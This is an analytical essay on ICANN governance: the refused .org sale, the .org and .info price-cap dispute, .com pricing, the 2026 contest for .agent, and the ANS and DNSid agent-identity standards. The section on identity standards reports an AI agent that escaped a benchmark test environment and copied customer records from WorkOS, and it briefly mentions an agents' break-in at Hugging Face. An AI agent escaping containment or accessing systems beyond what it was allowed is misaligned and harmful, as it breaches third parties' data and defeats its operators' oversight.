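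The board took the sale off its agenda and extended the deadline to 4 May. CircleID's *Dot-org sale delayed after California's Attorney General letter* (2020) reported ICANN's statement that Becerra had not taken PIR's latest promises into account. But on 30 April the directors refused consent. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) give their reasons, which overlapped heavily with Becerra's. The debt would benefit the Internet Society and the investors but not .org, and PIR had declined to say exactly how much each investor would own. Ethos had no experience of running a registry, and nothing stopped it from reselling PIR within a few years. The directors also did not want ICANN to have to enforce promises that PIR's non-profit status had made unnecessary.

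Ethos said the refusal "sets a dangerous precedent" (Murphy, 2020, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). The board left PIR free to apply again, but the sale never happened, and the Internet Society still owns PIR.

### Namecheap's challenge to the price decision

Refusing the sale did not bring back the caps. Namecheap, a registrar that manages more than 10 million names, had filed for independent review in February 2020, while the sale was pending. It also asked for an emergency order to freeze the sale, but an arbitrator refused in March. The full panel later dropped that part of the case because the sale had not gone through.

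The arbitrators ruled on the price caps in December 2022. They rejected Namecheap's claim of discrimination and found that it had complained too late about .biz. On .org and .info, they found that ICANN had not acted openly and transparently and had not followed the procedures meant to ensure it served the public interest. They also found that staff had made a decision that belonged to the board. In a passage quoted by Domain Incite, they said that lifting the caps was a policy matter, not "day-to-day operations".

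The arbitrators also objected to how ICANN staff had handled the comments. ICANN had relied on a 2009 analysis by the economist Dennis Carlton, who concluded that price caps on new domains would do consumers little good. A new domain has to attract customers who could go elsewhere. But a charity that has used its .org address for 20 years has printed it on leaflets and given it to donors, so moving is expensive, and a registry can exploit that by raising its prices. Many commenters had made this point, and the arbitrators found that staff had not answered them.

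Under ICANN's bylaws, however, the arbitrators could only recommend a remedy. They suggested that the board hire an economist to study whether .org and .info had enough market power to justify price caps. The board hired Gregory Leonard of Charles River Associates, who reported in 2024 that they did not. The price of .org had not risen since 2019, that of .info had risen no faster than the old cap allowed, and both had lost customers to other domains. Namecheap replied that the registries were probably waiting for the case to end before raising prices, and that Leonard had not estimated how many customers would leave if prices rose. Leonard said the data for such an estimate did not exist.

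On 10 November 2024 thirteen directors voted to leave the contracts without price caps, and two abstained. Namecheap persuaded a California court to confirm the arbitrators' findings in February 2025. In July the court refused to order ICANN to discuss prices with the registries, because ICANN had considered the recommendations as required. Namecheap dropped a second independent review in November 2025.

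Prices since then support both sides. PIR still had not raised the price of .org by February 2026, as Murphy (2026) reports in *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps*. The for-profit company that runs .info raised its price every year, from $10.84 in 2019 to $19 in 2025. Six increases of 10%, the most the cap allowed, would have taken it to $19.20, so the cap would have saved .info's customers very little. But an increase of 75% in six years doesn't suggest much pressure from competitors. PIR's non-profit status, which the sale would have ended, may explain .org's stable price better than competition does.

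### Presumptive renewal and the price of .com

ICANN could not easily have held another competition for .org in 2019, because PIR's contract carried a presumption of renewal. Verisign has the same advantage with .com, where far more money is at stake. Unless a court or arbitrator has found a fundamental breach that Verisign then fails to fix, ICANN must renew the company's contract at the end of each term, and a rival offering to run .com at half the price could not bid.

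There are good reasons for presumptive renewal. A registry has to invest in servers and security for decades, and a botched transfer could disrupt much of the world's commerce. Verisign (2026) says .com and .net have been available without interruption for 29 years. But presumptive renewal also removes the main pressure that competitive bidding would put on prices, so customers depend on whatever price limit the contract sets.

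The US Commerce Department is a party to the limit on .com prices, and it kept this part of its role after the 2016 handover. Verisign may raise the wholesale price by up to 7% in each of the last four years of a six-year period. Murphy (2026), in *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed*, reports that Verisign took the full 7% at the first opportunity in the current period, raising the price from $10.26 to $10.97 on 1 November 2026.

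An increase of 71 cents means little to the owner of one name, but Verisign collects it on every .com name. *Verisign Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports a combined 182.5 million .com and .net names in the third quarter of 2026. If about 12.5 million of them were .net names, 170 million were .com names, and each cent on the .com price is worth $1.7 million a year to Verisign.

| Permitted increase | Maximum price | Increase over $10.26 | Extra revenue per year |
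|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $10.97 | $0.71 | $121 million |
| 2027 | $11.73 | $1.47 | $250 million |
| 2028 | $12.55 | $2.29 | $389 million |
| 2029 | $13.42 | $3.16 | $537 million |

The table assumes that the number of names stays the same and every owner pays the new price for a full year. In practice the money arrives more slowly, because owners can renew for several years at the old price. The final figure of $13.42 matches Domain Name Wire's *Verisign raising wholesale .com prices* (2026).

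The first increase alone is worth $121 million a year to Verisign, about three-quarters of ICANN's annual budget. Most of it should be profit, since Verisign's operating margin was already 68% in 2025 and running the same names costs no more when their price goes up. Verisign therefore has far more at stake in the clause than the typical owner, who would pay less than a dollar more a year. In 2020, when ICANN amended the contract to permit increases of this size, Verisign also agreed to pay ICANN $20 million over five years for work on the security of the DNS. ICANN's critics drew attention to the payment, though the Commerce Department had already agreed to the increases in 2018.

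Renewing a registry's contract can also weaken the promises it made to win its domain. At the same meeting in November 2024, the board let ICM Registry drop its sponsorship, the commitment to a defined community that had been central to the .xxx dispute. Of the nine comments received, five opposed the change and two supported it. ICANN said the important obligations would continue as voluntary commitments in the new contract, and that it could enforce them. An applicant for a domain such as .agent may likewise make promises to get it, and years later ICANN will have to decide how many of them to keep in the contract.

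### Other explanations

A sincere belief in market pricing would explain the 2019 decision without any capture. ICANN had used its standard contract for more than 1,200 domains, its economist had advised against price caps on new domains, and treating every registry alike is a reasonable principle. In 2024 the directors added that ICANN is not a price regulator and lacks the expertise to be one. Yet its contract for .net still limits increases to 10% a year, as Murphy (2026) notes in *.net prices going up*. That cap fits neither explanation well, because Verisign is rich and well connected and would presumably have been the first to shed its limits if ICANN were captured.

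But a belief in markets doesn't explain why staff neither answered the objections in public nor asked the board to vote. Staff who were confident of their economics could have done both. These omissions are consistent with capture, but also with an organisation that regarded contract renewals as routine paperwork and public comments as a formality.

Legal caution may be the best explanation, because it covers both decisions. In 2019 a registry with a presumption of renewal was in a strong position to resist terms it disliked, while the thousands of people who had written in could do little. In April 2020 PIR could have sued if ICANN unreasonably refused consent, but by then the attorney general could sue if ICANN gave it. The board's long resolution repeatedly uses the word "reasonable" and reads as if written for a judge. If registries are normally the only ones able to sue, a body that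 gives way to whoever can take it to court will often make the same decisions as a captured one, even though it is not captured in the usual sense.

The refusal is evidence against the strong form of the capture thesis, because ICANN's directors turned down a deal that a major registry, its parent and a buyer with ties to former ICANN leaders all wanted. However, the Internet Commerce Association and many registrars opposed the deal, so the board did not have to defy the whole industry.

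### How much depended on Becerra

The directors wrote that Becerra's letter "does not alone determine or require this outcome". Some evidence supports that. ICANN had put its first questions to PIR in December 2019, a month before the attorney general's office got involved, and had asked for more in February and early April. The directors had also received about 30 briefings, and authorities in Pennsylvania, where PIR is registered, had not yet approved its conversion to a for-profit company.

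The sequence of events suggests that the letter played a larger role. The board was ready to decide on 17 April, cancelled the item after the letter came, and refused consent two weeks later. Nobody outside the board knows how it would have voted on the 17th, so the letter may have changed the result or only made a refusal safer. *ICANN Board Withholds Consent for a Change of Control* (Joly, 2020) preserves an exchange in which one participant in ICANN's non-commercial group thought that ICANN's phrase about having considered the attorney general's "opinions" was a euphemism, and that the letter was "More like threat to sue."

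The price caps offer a rough comparison. Much the same people objected to lifting them in 2019, in large numbers and with good arguments, and ICANN removed them anyway. The sale was a more drastic step and got far more publicity, but the most obvious difference is that in 2020 Becerra, an official with power over ICANN, took the objectors' side. The campaign probably mattered mainly because it reached him, and without him the board would probably have found it much harder to say no.

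Becerra used this power better than the US Commerce Department had used its own over .xxx in 2005, because he publicly held ICANN to its own articles. But a charity in Kenya with a .org address was benefiting from the decision of a Californian official who had no duty to it, and a different attorney general might have ignored the sale. Becerra also had this power only because ICANN was a charity. Most companies that filter agents' traffic or process their payments are ordinary businesses, and no attorney general is responsible for holding them to a public purpose.

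## The contest for .agent and the limits on what ICANN may regulate

Thirteen organisations applied to run .agent in 2026, when ICANN took applications for new top-level domains for the first time since 2012. No other name drew as many applicants, and several of the thirteen build AI agents. The winner will probably keep the registry for decades, because ICANN's contracts renew by default.

Applications for generic top-level domains (gTLDs) were open from 30 April to 12 August and cost $227,000 each, according to Agent Community's *CPE, auctions, and the 2026 gTLD round*. ICANN published the results on 7 October. The 1,615 active applications came from 481 applicants, including 198 in North America and seven in Africa, according to CircleID's *ICANN Reveals 1,615 Active Applications for 2026 New gTLD Round*.

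The applicants for .agent include OpenAI, Meta, Google's registry company (Charleston Road Registry) and the domain-name sellers XYZ.COM and Radix, according to CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs*. ICANN's list of competing applications has 13 for .agent, though some press reports counted ten applicants. There are also seven applications for .agi and five for .asi, and OpenAI applied for both. Anthropic applied only for .anthropic and .claude. The most contested name in the 2012 round was .app, according to CircleID's *From Apps to Agents*.

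### The community application

One bid for .agent comes from a non-profit, the Agent Community Foundation. Its founder, Balázs Nemethi, used to direct an industry group on digital identity. Nemethi (2026) writes in *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* that the community began in January 2025 and has nearly 30,000 members. Brave, Hugging Face and Replit are among the organisations that signed letters of support.

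Under the proposal, anyone registering a .agent name would have to accept responsibility for the agents that operate under it, and anyone dealing with such an agent could check that somebody had. The responsible party's identity could stay private until there was a real need to reveal it. Suppose an agent with a .agent name books 200 rooms at the Lisbon hotel and cancels them all on the day of arrival. The hotel would know from the name that someone had accepted responsibility, and it could ask the registry who. Whether it got an answer would depend largely on who decides if its need is real.

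A registry's main sanction is to suspend a name. That would hurt a business whose customers know its agent by that name, but a fraudster could register another name under .com the same day. Accepting responsibility for an agent also does not show how the agent will behave. It does give the hotel someone to pursue afterwards, which the hotel does not have now.

Nemethi's group wrote its registration policies as proposed contract text so that ICANN could enforce them against the registry, but ICANN may not be able to accept all of it.

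### Dyson's argument

The bid's best-known supporter is Esther Dyson, who chaired ICANN's first board from 1998 to 2000. She begins *A critical and timely question* by disclosing that she is an interested party because she is a named, unpaid adviser to the foundation.

Dyson argues that the law can threaten people because each person is unique and has something to lose. An AI system can be copied or altered and does not fear jail, so threats only work on the people behind it. She therefore wants every public-facing agent linked to a person or organisation that can be held accountable for it. She thinks companies that profit from agents, including OpenAI and Anthropic, should not check that link, though she welcomes those two companies' calls for regulation. She compares her proposed registry to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes public companies open their books to outside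 auditors.

Dyson would also require anyone who registers a .agent name to carry liability insurance. An insurer that may have to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to examine it closely, and Dyson would trust its judgment over a marketing firm's. This is probably the most practical idea in her essay, because it would provide money for victims while the law on liability is still unsettled. But insurers price risk from past losses, and agents have a short history. Dyson accepts that insurance would add cost and calls it "good friction", though high premiums would fall hardest on small developers, whom the foundation says it wants to represent.

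She has little faith in ICANN as a regulator. She calls it "pretty laissez-faire" because it lets each registry decide most questions about who registrants are and what they do. She worked with its At-Large committee and found that it struggled to interest ordinary users, for whom domain names are a minor matter. She also fought the sale of .org, which she describes as ICANN's attempt to sell the registry, although the seller was the Internet Society. She wants ICANN to be a "scaffold" that supplies the name and the contract, while the registry governs.

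That plan is coherent, but it means the registry cannot rely on ICANN for its right to govern and would have to earn that right from the people its rules affect. The registry is also less independent than Dyson suggests. The supporters she lists include Alibaba Cloud, Oracle and Replit, which also make money from agents or from hosting them.

### How ICANN will choose the winner

ICANN has begun checking whether the proposed names look too much like existing ones or clash with names already in use on private networks. Anyone can comment, and formal objections can be filed from 17 November 2026 to 16 March 2027, according to *New gTLDs* (Guillon, 2026). Objections can be made on four grounds: confusion with another name, infringement of legal rights, harm to the public interest, and opposition from the community that the name refers to. Governments can also intervene, through early warnings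 or the advice of the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC).

If more than one application for .agent survives, the Agent Community Foundation can ask for a Community Priority Evaluation. Independent experts appointed by ICANN score the application out of 16, and it needs 12 to pass. *Module 5 Contention Set Resolution* of the Applicant Guidebook, ICANN's rulebook for the round, sets the criteria. The last column below is a fairly generous guess at how the .agent bid might score.

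| Criterion | Maximum | What full marks require | Guess for .agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community establishment | 6 | The applicant is the sole organising body of an active, recognised and lasting community | 5 |
| Match between name and community | 4 | The public would associate the name with this community | 1 |
| Registration policies | 2 | Only members can register, and rules on names fit the community's purpose | 2 |
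| Endorsement | 4 | A majority of the community supports the bid, with no relevant opposition | 4 |
| Total | 16 | | 12 |

The bid would lose one point on the first criterion because other organisations also represent people who build agents. It would lose three on the second because "agent" has common meanings unrelated to software, such as estate agent and travel agent. That leaves exactly 12 points, so the bid would fall to 11 and fail if even a relevant minority opposed it and gave clear reasons. OpenAI, Meta and Google all build agents and want the name, and any of them could write a letter opposing the bid.

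The instructions to the experts make this harder to predict. ICANN's *Community Priority Evaluation (CPE) Vendor Evaluation Guide* (2026) gives two points for a partial match between name and community, where the Guidebook gives one. On the guide's scale, the bid could still pass with 12 points despite minority opposition. Under the guide's own terms, the Guidebook prevails if the two differ, so the lower score should stand, but the discrepancy could prompt litigation because it could decide the most contested name of the round.

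The foundation must also decide how broadly to define its community. If the community includes everyone who builds or operates agents, the foundation's 30,000 members may be far from a majority, and a bid without majority support scores zero for endorsement. If it includes roughly the foundation's own members, majority support is easy to show, but "agent" then describes many more people than the community contains. The experts must look out for communities "construed merely to get a highly desired generic word". The Agent Community was less than 16 months old when the window opened, which weakens its case.

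If the foundation's bid is the only community bid to pass, it wins and its 12 rivals are eliminated. If it fails, the foundation has 21 days to challenge a factual or procedural error, and different experts from the same firm review the challenge. After that, all the applicants go to auction. The price rises in steps until one bidder remains, who pays the amount at which the runner-up dropped out.

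Dyson admits that the foundation cannot afford to win an auction. ICANN gives applicants in financial need a discount of up to 35%, but the discount shrinks as the price rises and disappears above $9 million. The .web auction reached $135 million in 2016, and OpenAI and Meta can pay more than the bidders for .web could.

The rivals cannot make a deal either. ICANN has banned joint ventures, the private auctions that settled some contests in the 2012 round, and almost any discussion between applicants about their competing bids. These bans stop people from applying for names just to be paid to withdraw. But they also stop OpenAI, Google and the foundation from agreeing to run .agent together as a neutral registry, which might have been the best outcome for everyone else.

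No decision on .agent is close. ICANN confirmed on 17 November that 1,610 applications would proceed, 16 of them community bids, according to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*. Applicants for 152 names had switched to a second choice, so .agent may now have fewer than 13 bids. The experts need 90 to 180 days and cannot start until objections are over, so the earliest date for a community result is about mid-June 2027.

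Community priority has also been criticized. CircleID's *ICANN’s Community TLD Policy Faces Renewed Scrutiny as 2026 gTLD Round Advances* reports that the domain company BRS Media wrote to ICANN on 4 November, asking it to investigate whether the community domains of 2012 had served their communities. ICANN had conceded in July that it had no way to retire a community domain merely because few people used it. George Bundy, who runs BRS Media, wrote that a registry can keep to its contract "and still fail the community". A .agent registry could likewise enforce its rules on a few hundred names while most agents operated elsewhere.

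### A community registry or an AI company

Nemethi, quoted by Dyson, warns that if an AI company wins the auction for .agent, it would probably "control the naming layer for every AI agent on the internet". This is exaggerated, because agents can work under any domain and engineers are developing identity records that do not depend on .agent. Dyson expects .agent to serve mainly consumers and small businesses, since large companies will have their own contracts and security.

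Whoever won .agent would have to accept the commitments that ICANN's *Module 7 String and Application Evaluation Procedures* lists for every new registry. Each registry must publish clear registration policies, follow general principles of openness and non-discrimination, and check its domain for abuse such as phishing. A registry for a generic word also cannot reserve all the names for itself and its affiliates, so OpenAI could not keep .agent for its own agents.

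OpenAI could still do a good deal to favour its own agents. The standard contract has no price cap, so OpenAI could set any wholesale price. It might make every registrant verify its identity through an OpenAI account, or suspend a competitor's agent for a security problem it would tolerate in its own. The non-discrimination commitment might cover such cases, but somebody would have to notice and complain. The foundation would have less reason to act this way because it sells no agents.

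The foundation would also have to put its rules on eligibility and names into the contract. These rules would bind any later operator of .agent, and a dispute procedure covers claims that the registry has broken them. An AI company that applied in the ordinary way could adopt similar rules as its own policy and drop them the following year. But even contractual promises can weaken, as when ICANN let the .xxx registry give up its sponsored community in 2024.

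The case for an AI company running .agent is mostly about money and competence. Checking who stands behind each name is expensive, and a new non-profit that lives on registration fees would lose income every time it turned someone away. OpenAI could run the registry at a loss for years. It also has a reputation to protect, but that does not guarantee control, as its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July shows.

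XYZ.COM or Radix might well be the least interested in governing agents. They earn money by selling names, and would probably sell .agent names to anyone who paid, including people with no agent. Favouritism would be less of a worry, but the Lisbon hotel would learn nothing from a .agent name.

On balance, the community registry looks like the better owner, mainly because it has less to gain from abusing the position. But its plan would make that position more valuable. If .agent becomes a trusted sign of accountability, sites will start to prefer it, and developers will find it harder to do without. The foundation would then hold much of the power that Nemethi fears an AI company would have.

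### The bylaw and the decision of June 2024

ICANN's bylaws limit what any of these registries could promise in a contract. Under section 1.1(c), which ICANN quotes in a note to the Guidebook, ICANN "shall not regulate" services that use "the Internet's unique identifiers", which include domain names, or "the content that such services carry or provide", unless this falls within its express mission. That mission is to keep the system of names and numbers stable and secure. To regulate, in this clause, means to "impose rules and restrictions".

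This clause is among the limits on ICANN's mission from the 2016 reforms. It caused trouble when ICANN planned the new round, because applicants often make extra promises, which ICANN calls Registry Voluntary Commitments, to win over a government or an objector. Once such a promise is in the contract, ICANN has to enforce it. For example, if an applicant for a children's domain promised to keep out violent images, ICANN's staff might have to decide which images were violent.

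On 8 June 2024 the board resolved to exclude from new contracts all commitments "that restrict content in gTLDs", according to the text Justine (2024) posted to an ICANN mailing list. Becky Burr, the former Commerce official and by then an ICANN director, explained the decision to governments two days later in Kigali. According to Murphy (2024) in *ICANN*, she said the board had asked its lawyers whether the bylaws let it accept and enforce such commitments, and had concluded that they did not.

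ICANN's non-commercial group had campaigned hardest for this result. As Internet Governance Project's *In Victory for Free Expression Online* (2024) explains, the group feared that "voluntary" commitments would not be voluntary in practice. A government could threaten to oppose an application until the applicant promised to police speech, and ICANN would then enforce that promise worldwide, without the government having to pass a law. The fear is plausible, since the GAC had pressed ICANN to make ICM's promises enforceable in the .xxx dispute. Members of the non-commercial group threatened to file for independent review if the board went ahead. Registries and registrars also opposed content commitments, perhaps partly because they would have had to carry them out.

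ICANN's business and trademark groups took the other side, as did the At-Large committee, which represents users. The strongest argument for their position is that promises mean little without enforcement, because an applicant can offer strict rules to get past an objection and then ignore them once it has the domain and the objector can no longer stop it. If ICANN considers a promise when awarding a domain, it seems odd for it to disclaim any interest in whether the registry keeps that promise.

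ICANN could have tried to meet both concerns by hiring an outside body to enforce the commitments. Burr said the board had ruled this out too, citing American case law and the First Amendment. That is puzzling, because the First Amendment restrains governments and ICANN is a private corporation. The board kept its legal advice confidential, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Burr also warned that independent arbitrators who struck down a single commitment might put the commitments in every other registry's contract at risk.

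There are several exceptions:

- The bylaws protect public interest commitments that registries made in the 2012 round, even where these concern content.
- Every registry must have its registrars ban malware, phishing, piracy, counterfeiting, fraud and other illegal activity in their contracts with customers. Some of this is plainly about content.
- Domains in sensitive fields carry extra duties. Registrants in .bet, for instance, must state that they hold any licence they need.
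- Registries may adopt whatever content rules they like outside the contract, as long as the rules do not conflict with ICANN's agreements and policies. ICANN will not enforce them.

The third exception might matter for .agent. ICANN puts a name in the mildest of its sensitive categories if consumers are likely to trust it and could be harmed as a result, which seems to describe a name for software that spends people's money. Registrants would then have to comply with all applicable laws and take reasonable care of any sensitive health and financial data they collect. After the comment period, ICANN will decide whether .agent belongs in this category, and the applicant cannot challenge the decision.

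### Which rules for agents ICANN could enforce

To be included in a contract, a commitment must be compulsory, be clear and measurable, state any limits, and comply with ICANN's bylaws. It should not normally duplicate existing law. The Guidebook defines content as "the substance of a message being delivered", as distinct from how and when it is delivered, and by whom. It gives eligibility requirements and adherence to industry standards as examples of commitments that do not restrict content. The table applies this test to rules a .agent registry might want. ICANN makes the final decision on each rule, so the table's answers are only inferences.

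| Rule | Could it enter the contract? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone identifiable accepts responsibility for the agent | Probably | It concerns who may register |
| The registrant carries liability insurance | Probably | It is a measurable condition of eligibility |
| The agent signs its web requests in a standard format | Possibly | It is technical, but it governs a service |
| The agent does not defraud people | Already there in part | Registrars must ban fraud in their customers' contracts |
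| The agent asks its user before spending over 100 euros | Probably not | It governs what a service does |
| The agent tells people that it is software | Probably not | It dictates part of a message |
| The agent gives no medical advice | No | It restricts the substance of messages |

The spending rule is the hardest to classify. It does not restrict any message, so the June 2024 resolution does not clearly exclude it. ICANN's *What criteria are used to evaluate Registry Voluntary Commitments* also singles out "content-based restrictions". But the bylaw also protects services, and an agent that books hotels under a .agent name is a service that uses a domain name. ICANN's board has also said that every term in a contract must serve the stable and secure operation of the naming system, which a limit on an agent's spending does not do.

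A registry could reply that ICANN is not regulating a company when it enforces a promise the company chose to make. ICANN's board did not accept that argument for promises about content in 2024, and it would need a good reason to accept it for promises about conduct.

ICANN should therefore be able to approve the Agent Community Foundation's central idea, because it concerns who stands behind a name. The bid needs that approval, since a community application cannot proceed unless ICANN approves its registration policies for the contract. ICANN could probably approve Dyson's insurance requirement as well. Rules on how agents behave after registration would mostly depend on the registry alone.

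ICANN could act if the registry let people register without accepting responsibility, because that would break the registry's contract, but it would do nothing if the registry stopped enforcing a spending limit that it had adopted as its own policy. A written agreement with a consumer group would not change this, because ICANN refuses to enforce such side agreements.

Developers would also have few ways to challenge a registry's decision. Suppose the registry suspends a small company's domain name because the company's agent broke the spending rule, but the company says its user had approved the purchase. The Independent Review Process covers ICANN's conduct, so it would not hear a complaint about a registry's own policy. The company could use whatever appeal the registry offered or go to court, probably in the registry's home country and under terms the registry had written.

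### Narrow powers and legitimacy

The Internet Governance Project called the 2024 decision a good example of how the limits on ICANN's mission were working. A serious argument for those limits is that ICANN has no electorate, and its claim to govern rests largely on the need for somebody to keep one consistent list of names. That need justifies decisions about the list, but not about what people may say or what their software may buy. Scharpf's point that policies need more justification when more is at stake supports the same conclusion. Outsiders can also tell more easily when a body with a narrow mission has exceeded it.

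However, ICANN's role has always been broader than this argument assumes. It created the arbitration system used to decide who keeps a name in a trademark dispute, and its contracts already require registrars to ban piracy and fraud. It will also choose who runs .agent. If the candidates are a non-profit with strict rules and a company that sells to anyone, ICANN will in effect be deciding how much regulation agents face there. Under the bylaw, ICANN does not have to write the rules for .agent or answer for them, but the registry will still have power over its registrants.

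A body that regulated agents' conduct could not claim, as ICANN does, that it only coordinates names. It would have to decide contested questions, such as how much freedom a user may give an agent and whose losses matter most. Financial regulators legitimately decide comparable questions, but they work under statutes, and people can appeal their decisions to courts. A .agent registry would start with neither a statute nor a public right of appeal, and its contract with ICANN would not provide them for rules that ICANN refuses to enforce.

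At first, the registry can offer easy exit. A developer who dislikes the rules of .agent can use a .com name, so the rules resemble those of a club that nobody has to join. If hotels and shops began to turn away agents from any other domain, the registry would need a much better appeals process and would need to give developers and users some say in its rules.

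## Agent Name Service and DNSid, two industry standards for agent identity

On 25 October 2026 an AI agent got into an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login and identity software. Five days later it copied customer records in bulk, including phone numbers and summaries of sales calls. When WorkOS announced the break-in on 2 November, in *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), it was still looking for the intruder.

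A security researcher then wrote to WorkOS and took responsibility. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent had escaped from a test environment while the researcher was running cybersecurity benchmarks. The researcher sent timestamps and details of the agent's requests, which WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched to the company's logs. Without that message, WorkOS might never have learned whose agent it was. In CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, Alan Wallace writes that the agent "carried nothing that said who answered for it".

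Two companies that sell domain names have developed standards to fill this gap: Agent Name Service (ANS), from GoDaddy, the largest registrar, and DNSid, from the registry company Identity Digital. Both standards tie an agent to a domain name, and therefore to whoever controls that name. They work under any top-level domain, so neither depends on who wins control of .agent.

Neither standard would have helped WorkOS much. The agent got in because the tool was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines. A tool with such weak security is unlikely to have required proof of identity, and nothing would have forced an escaped agent to provide it. The standards are more useful for agents that need a service's permission, such as one that books hotel rooms.

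### How Agent Name Service works

Before GoDaddy became involved, Narajala, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed a directory of agents in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, with a registration authority that would check the legal entity behind each agent. GoDaddy then had a version running on its own certificate and DNS systems months before the Linux Foundation took on the project, according to the news site It's FOSS. Courtney, who works for GoDaddy, describes the revised design with Narajala and colleagues in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (2026).

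Suppose a travel company registers the agent that tried to book the Lisbon hotel. Its name might be `ans://v2.1.0.booking.example.com`, in which 2.1.0 is the version of the software and the rest is a domain name the company controls. Registration has five steps:

1. The company sends a registration authority the domain name, the version, at least one address for reaching the agent, and a request for an identity certificate.
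2. The authority checks that the company controls the domain, by asking it to place a code in the domain's DNS records or on its website.
3. The authority obtains an identity certificate, which ties the agent's cryptographic key to its full name, including the version. The agent also needs an ordinary website certificate for the domain.
4. The authority enters the registration in a log that nobody can alter afterwards without leaving evidence.
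5. The company installs the certificates and publishes DNS records that the authority has drafted.

One of those records might look like this:

```
_ans.booking.example.com  TXT  "v=ans1; version=v2.1.0; p=mcp; mode=direct"
```

Other software can read the first record to learn that version 2.1.0 uses MCP, a common protocol for connecting AI models to tools, and accepts connections directly at that domain. A second record gives the location of the log entry. When the agent visits the hotel's site, the hotel's server can request the identity certificate and compare it with the log.

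A valid registration proves only that whoever controlled booking.example.com declared version 2.1.0 on a certain date. Courtney and colleagues begin with a company's payment agent that must rule out a fraudster with a look-alike domain before it sends $50,000 to a supplier's agent. But the fraudster controls the look-alike domain and could register it too. Optional details, such as an official identification number for the company, would help expose the fraud, but only if the payment agent required them. The 2025 design was stricter about this.

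The version number has a similar weakness. Operators must register every change to an agent's software, but the log records only what they declare, and a way to check the running code is still future work. Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, goes further in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, writing that businesses could verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version and confirm what agents "are authorized to do". In the April 2026 draft, however, a user's authorisation travels in a separate token.

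Registration also doesn't show how an agent behaves. Courtney and colleagues leave that to outside auditors and to services that would score agents on their transactions and disputes. A busy hotel would probably look at the score first, so the companies that calculate scores could have more power over developers than the registration authority does.

### How DNSid works

DNSid does less. As Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, describes it, there is no registration authority, and the agent's name does not include a version. The owner publishes one signed text record for each agent. For the booking agent it would be at `_dnsid.booking.example.com`, with seven required parts:

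| Tag | Content for the booking agent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| v | DNSid1 | Identifies the version of the standard |
| gi | example.com | Names the accountable owner's domain |
| ek | Address of the owner's public keys | Lets anyone check the owner's signature |
| ku | Address of the agent's public keys | Lets anyone check messages from the agent |
| lr | Reference to a log entry | Leads to the identity's history |
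| su | Address of a status service | Shows whether the identity is still active |
| sg | The owner's signature | Exposes any change to the record |

To check the agent, the hotel's server looks up the record, fetches the owner's keys and verifies the signature. It then finds the log entry that created the identity. Both the owner's key and the agent's key must have signed that entry, so a fraudster cannot name a respectable company as the owner. The server then queries the status service to check that the identity is active. If it gets no answer, it must not treat the identity as active.

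The log is DNSid's main advantage over an ordinary DNS record, which shows only who controls a name today. Ihsanullah gives the example of an agent that signs a financial report and then shuts down. Months later, an auditor could use the log to find out which owner was responsible and whether the agent's key was valid when it signed.

However, casual observers see only the domain name, and finding the owner behind it may require help from a registrar or a court. Ihsanullah calls this "pseudonymity with pierceability." When a platform hosts agents for its customers, the platform counts as the owner. That gives a hotel a company to pursue, but also gives the platform a reason to turn away customers it considers risky. DNSid does not cover whether an owner is trustworthy or what an agent does.

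Ihsanullah writes that accountability and privacy are strongest when each agent has its own domain. That advice would benefit Ihsanullah's employer, Identity Digital (formerly Donuts), which runs .info and many newer domains. At .info's 2025 wholesale price of $19, a company with 1,000 agents would pay $19,000 a year for separate domains, but nothing extra for names under a domain it already owned. Separate domains do make it harder for outsiders to link a company's agents, and the draft also allows a company to put all its agents under one domain.

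### Who writes the standards

Identity Digital (2026) submitted DNSid to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in June. The IETF has no formal members, and anyone can join its mailing lists. The chairs of a working group judge when it has reached "rough consensus" rather than counting votes, and participants can appeal. This process is more open than ICANN's, though most regular participants are paid by their employers to take part.

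However, anyone can submit a draft, and submission does not imply approval. DNSid is one engineer's proposal, and no working group had adopted it when the June version appeared. That version expires on 31 December. *DNS-Anchored Identity Discovery for Autonomous Agents* (Noss and Jeftovic, 2026) is one of the competing drafts. Jeftovic works for the registrar easyDNS, so the domain industry is behind that draft as well. Vint Cerf, who chaired ICANN during the .xxx dispute, joined the DNSid project's advisory board in July, and Identity Digital spun off its DNSid work in September as a company called Known.

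ANS, by contrast, has joined the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced this on 10 November, and its chief executive promised "neutral governance". Eleven organisations support the project, and CircleID names Cisco, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Infoblox and Salesforce among them. In June, the Linux Foundation had invited businesses, AI developers, infrastructure providers and security researchers to take part. It did not mention consumer groups, although consumers will be affected by agents' mistakes.

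A technical steering committee controls the specification. It is likely to work like the committees in other Linux Foundation projects. Under LF Networking's charter, the committee seeks consensus and, if that fails, holds a vote in which each voting member has one vote. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, the charter of a project for communication between agents, has nearly the same wording. Under such rules a company cannot buy extra votes on technical questions. Many of the foundation's projects also have a separate board that controls the budget, and the biggest sponsors can appoint members to it.

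Who sits on the committee matters more than how it votes. Young projects tend to give seats to the people who already write the code, and at ANS many of those people probably work for GoDaddy. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an AI-written news summary, gives a small example. The foundation had called the specification "formalized" although all seven of its documents were still early drafts, and a GoDaddy employee had proposed marking them as active.

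### Who can revoke an identity

The steering committee writes the standard, but a registration authority decides what happens to each agent. Under the April draft, the authority must revoke a registration when control of the domain changes, and it also revokes one when the operator repeatedly fails to prove control. If several outside monitors report, and the authority confirms, that an agent's published records no longer match the log, the authority can have search services hide the agent until the operator fixes the problem.

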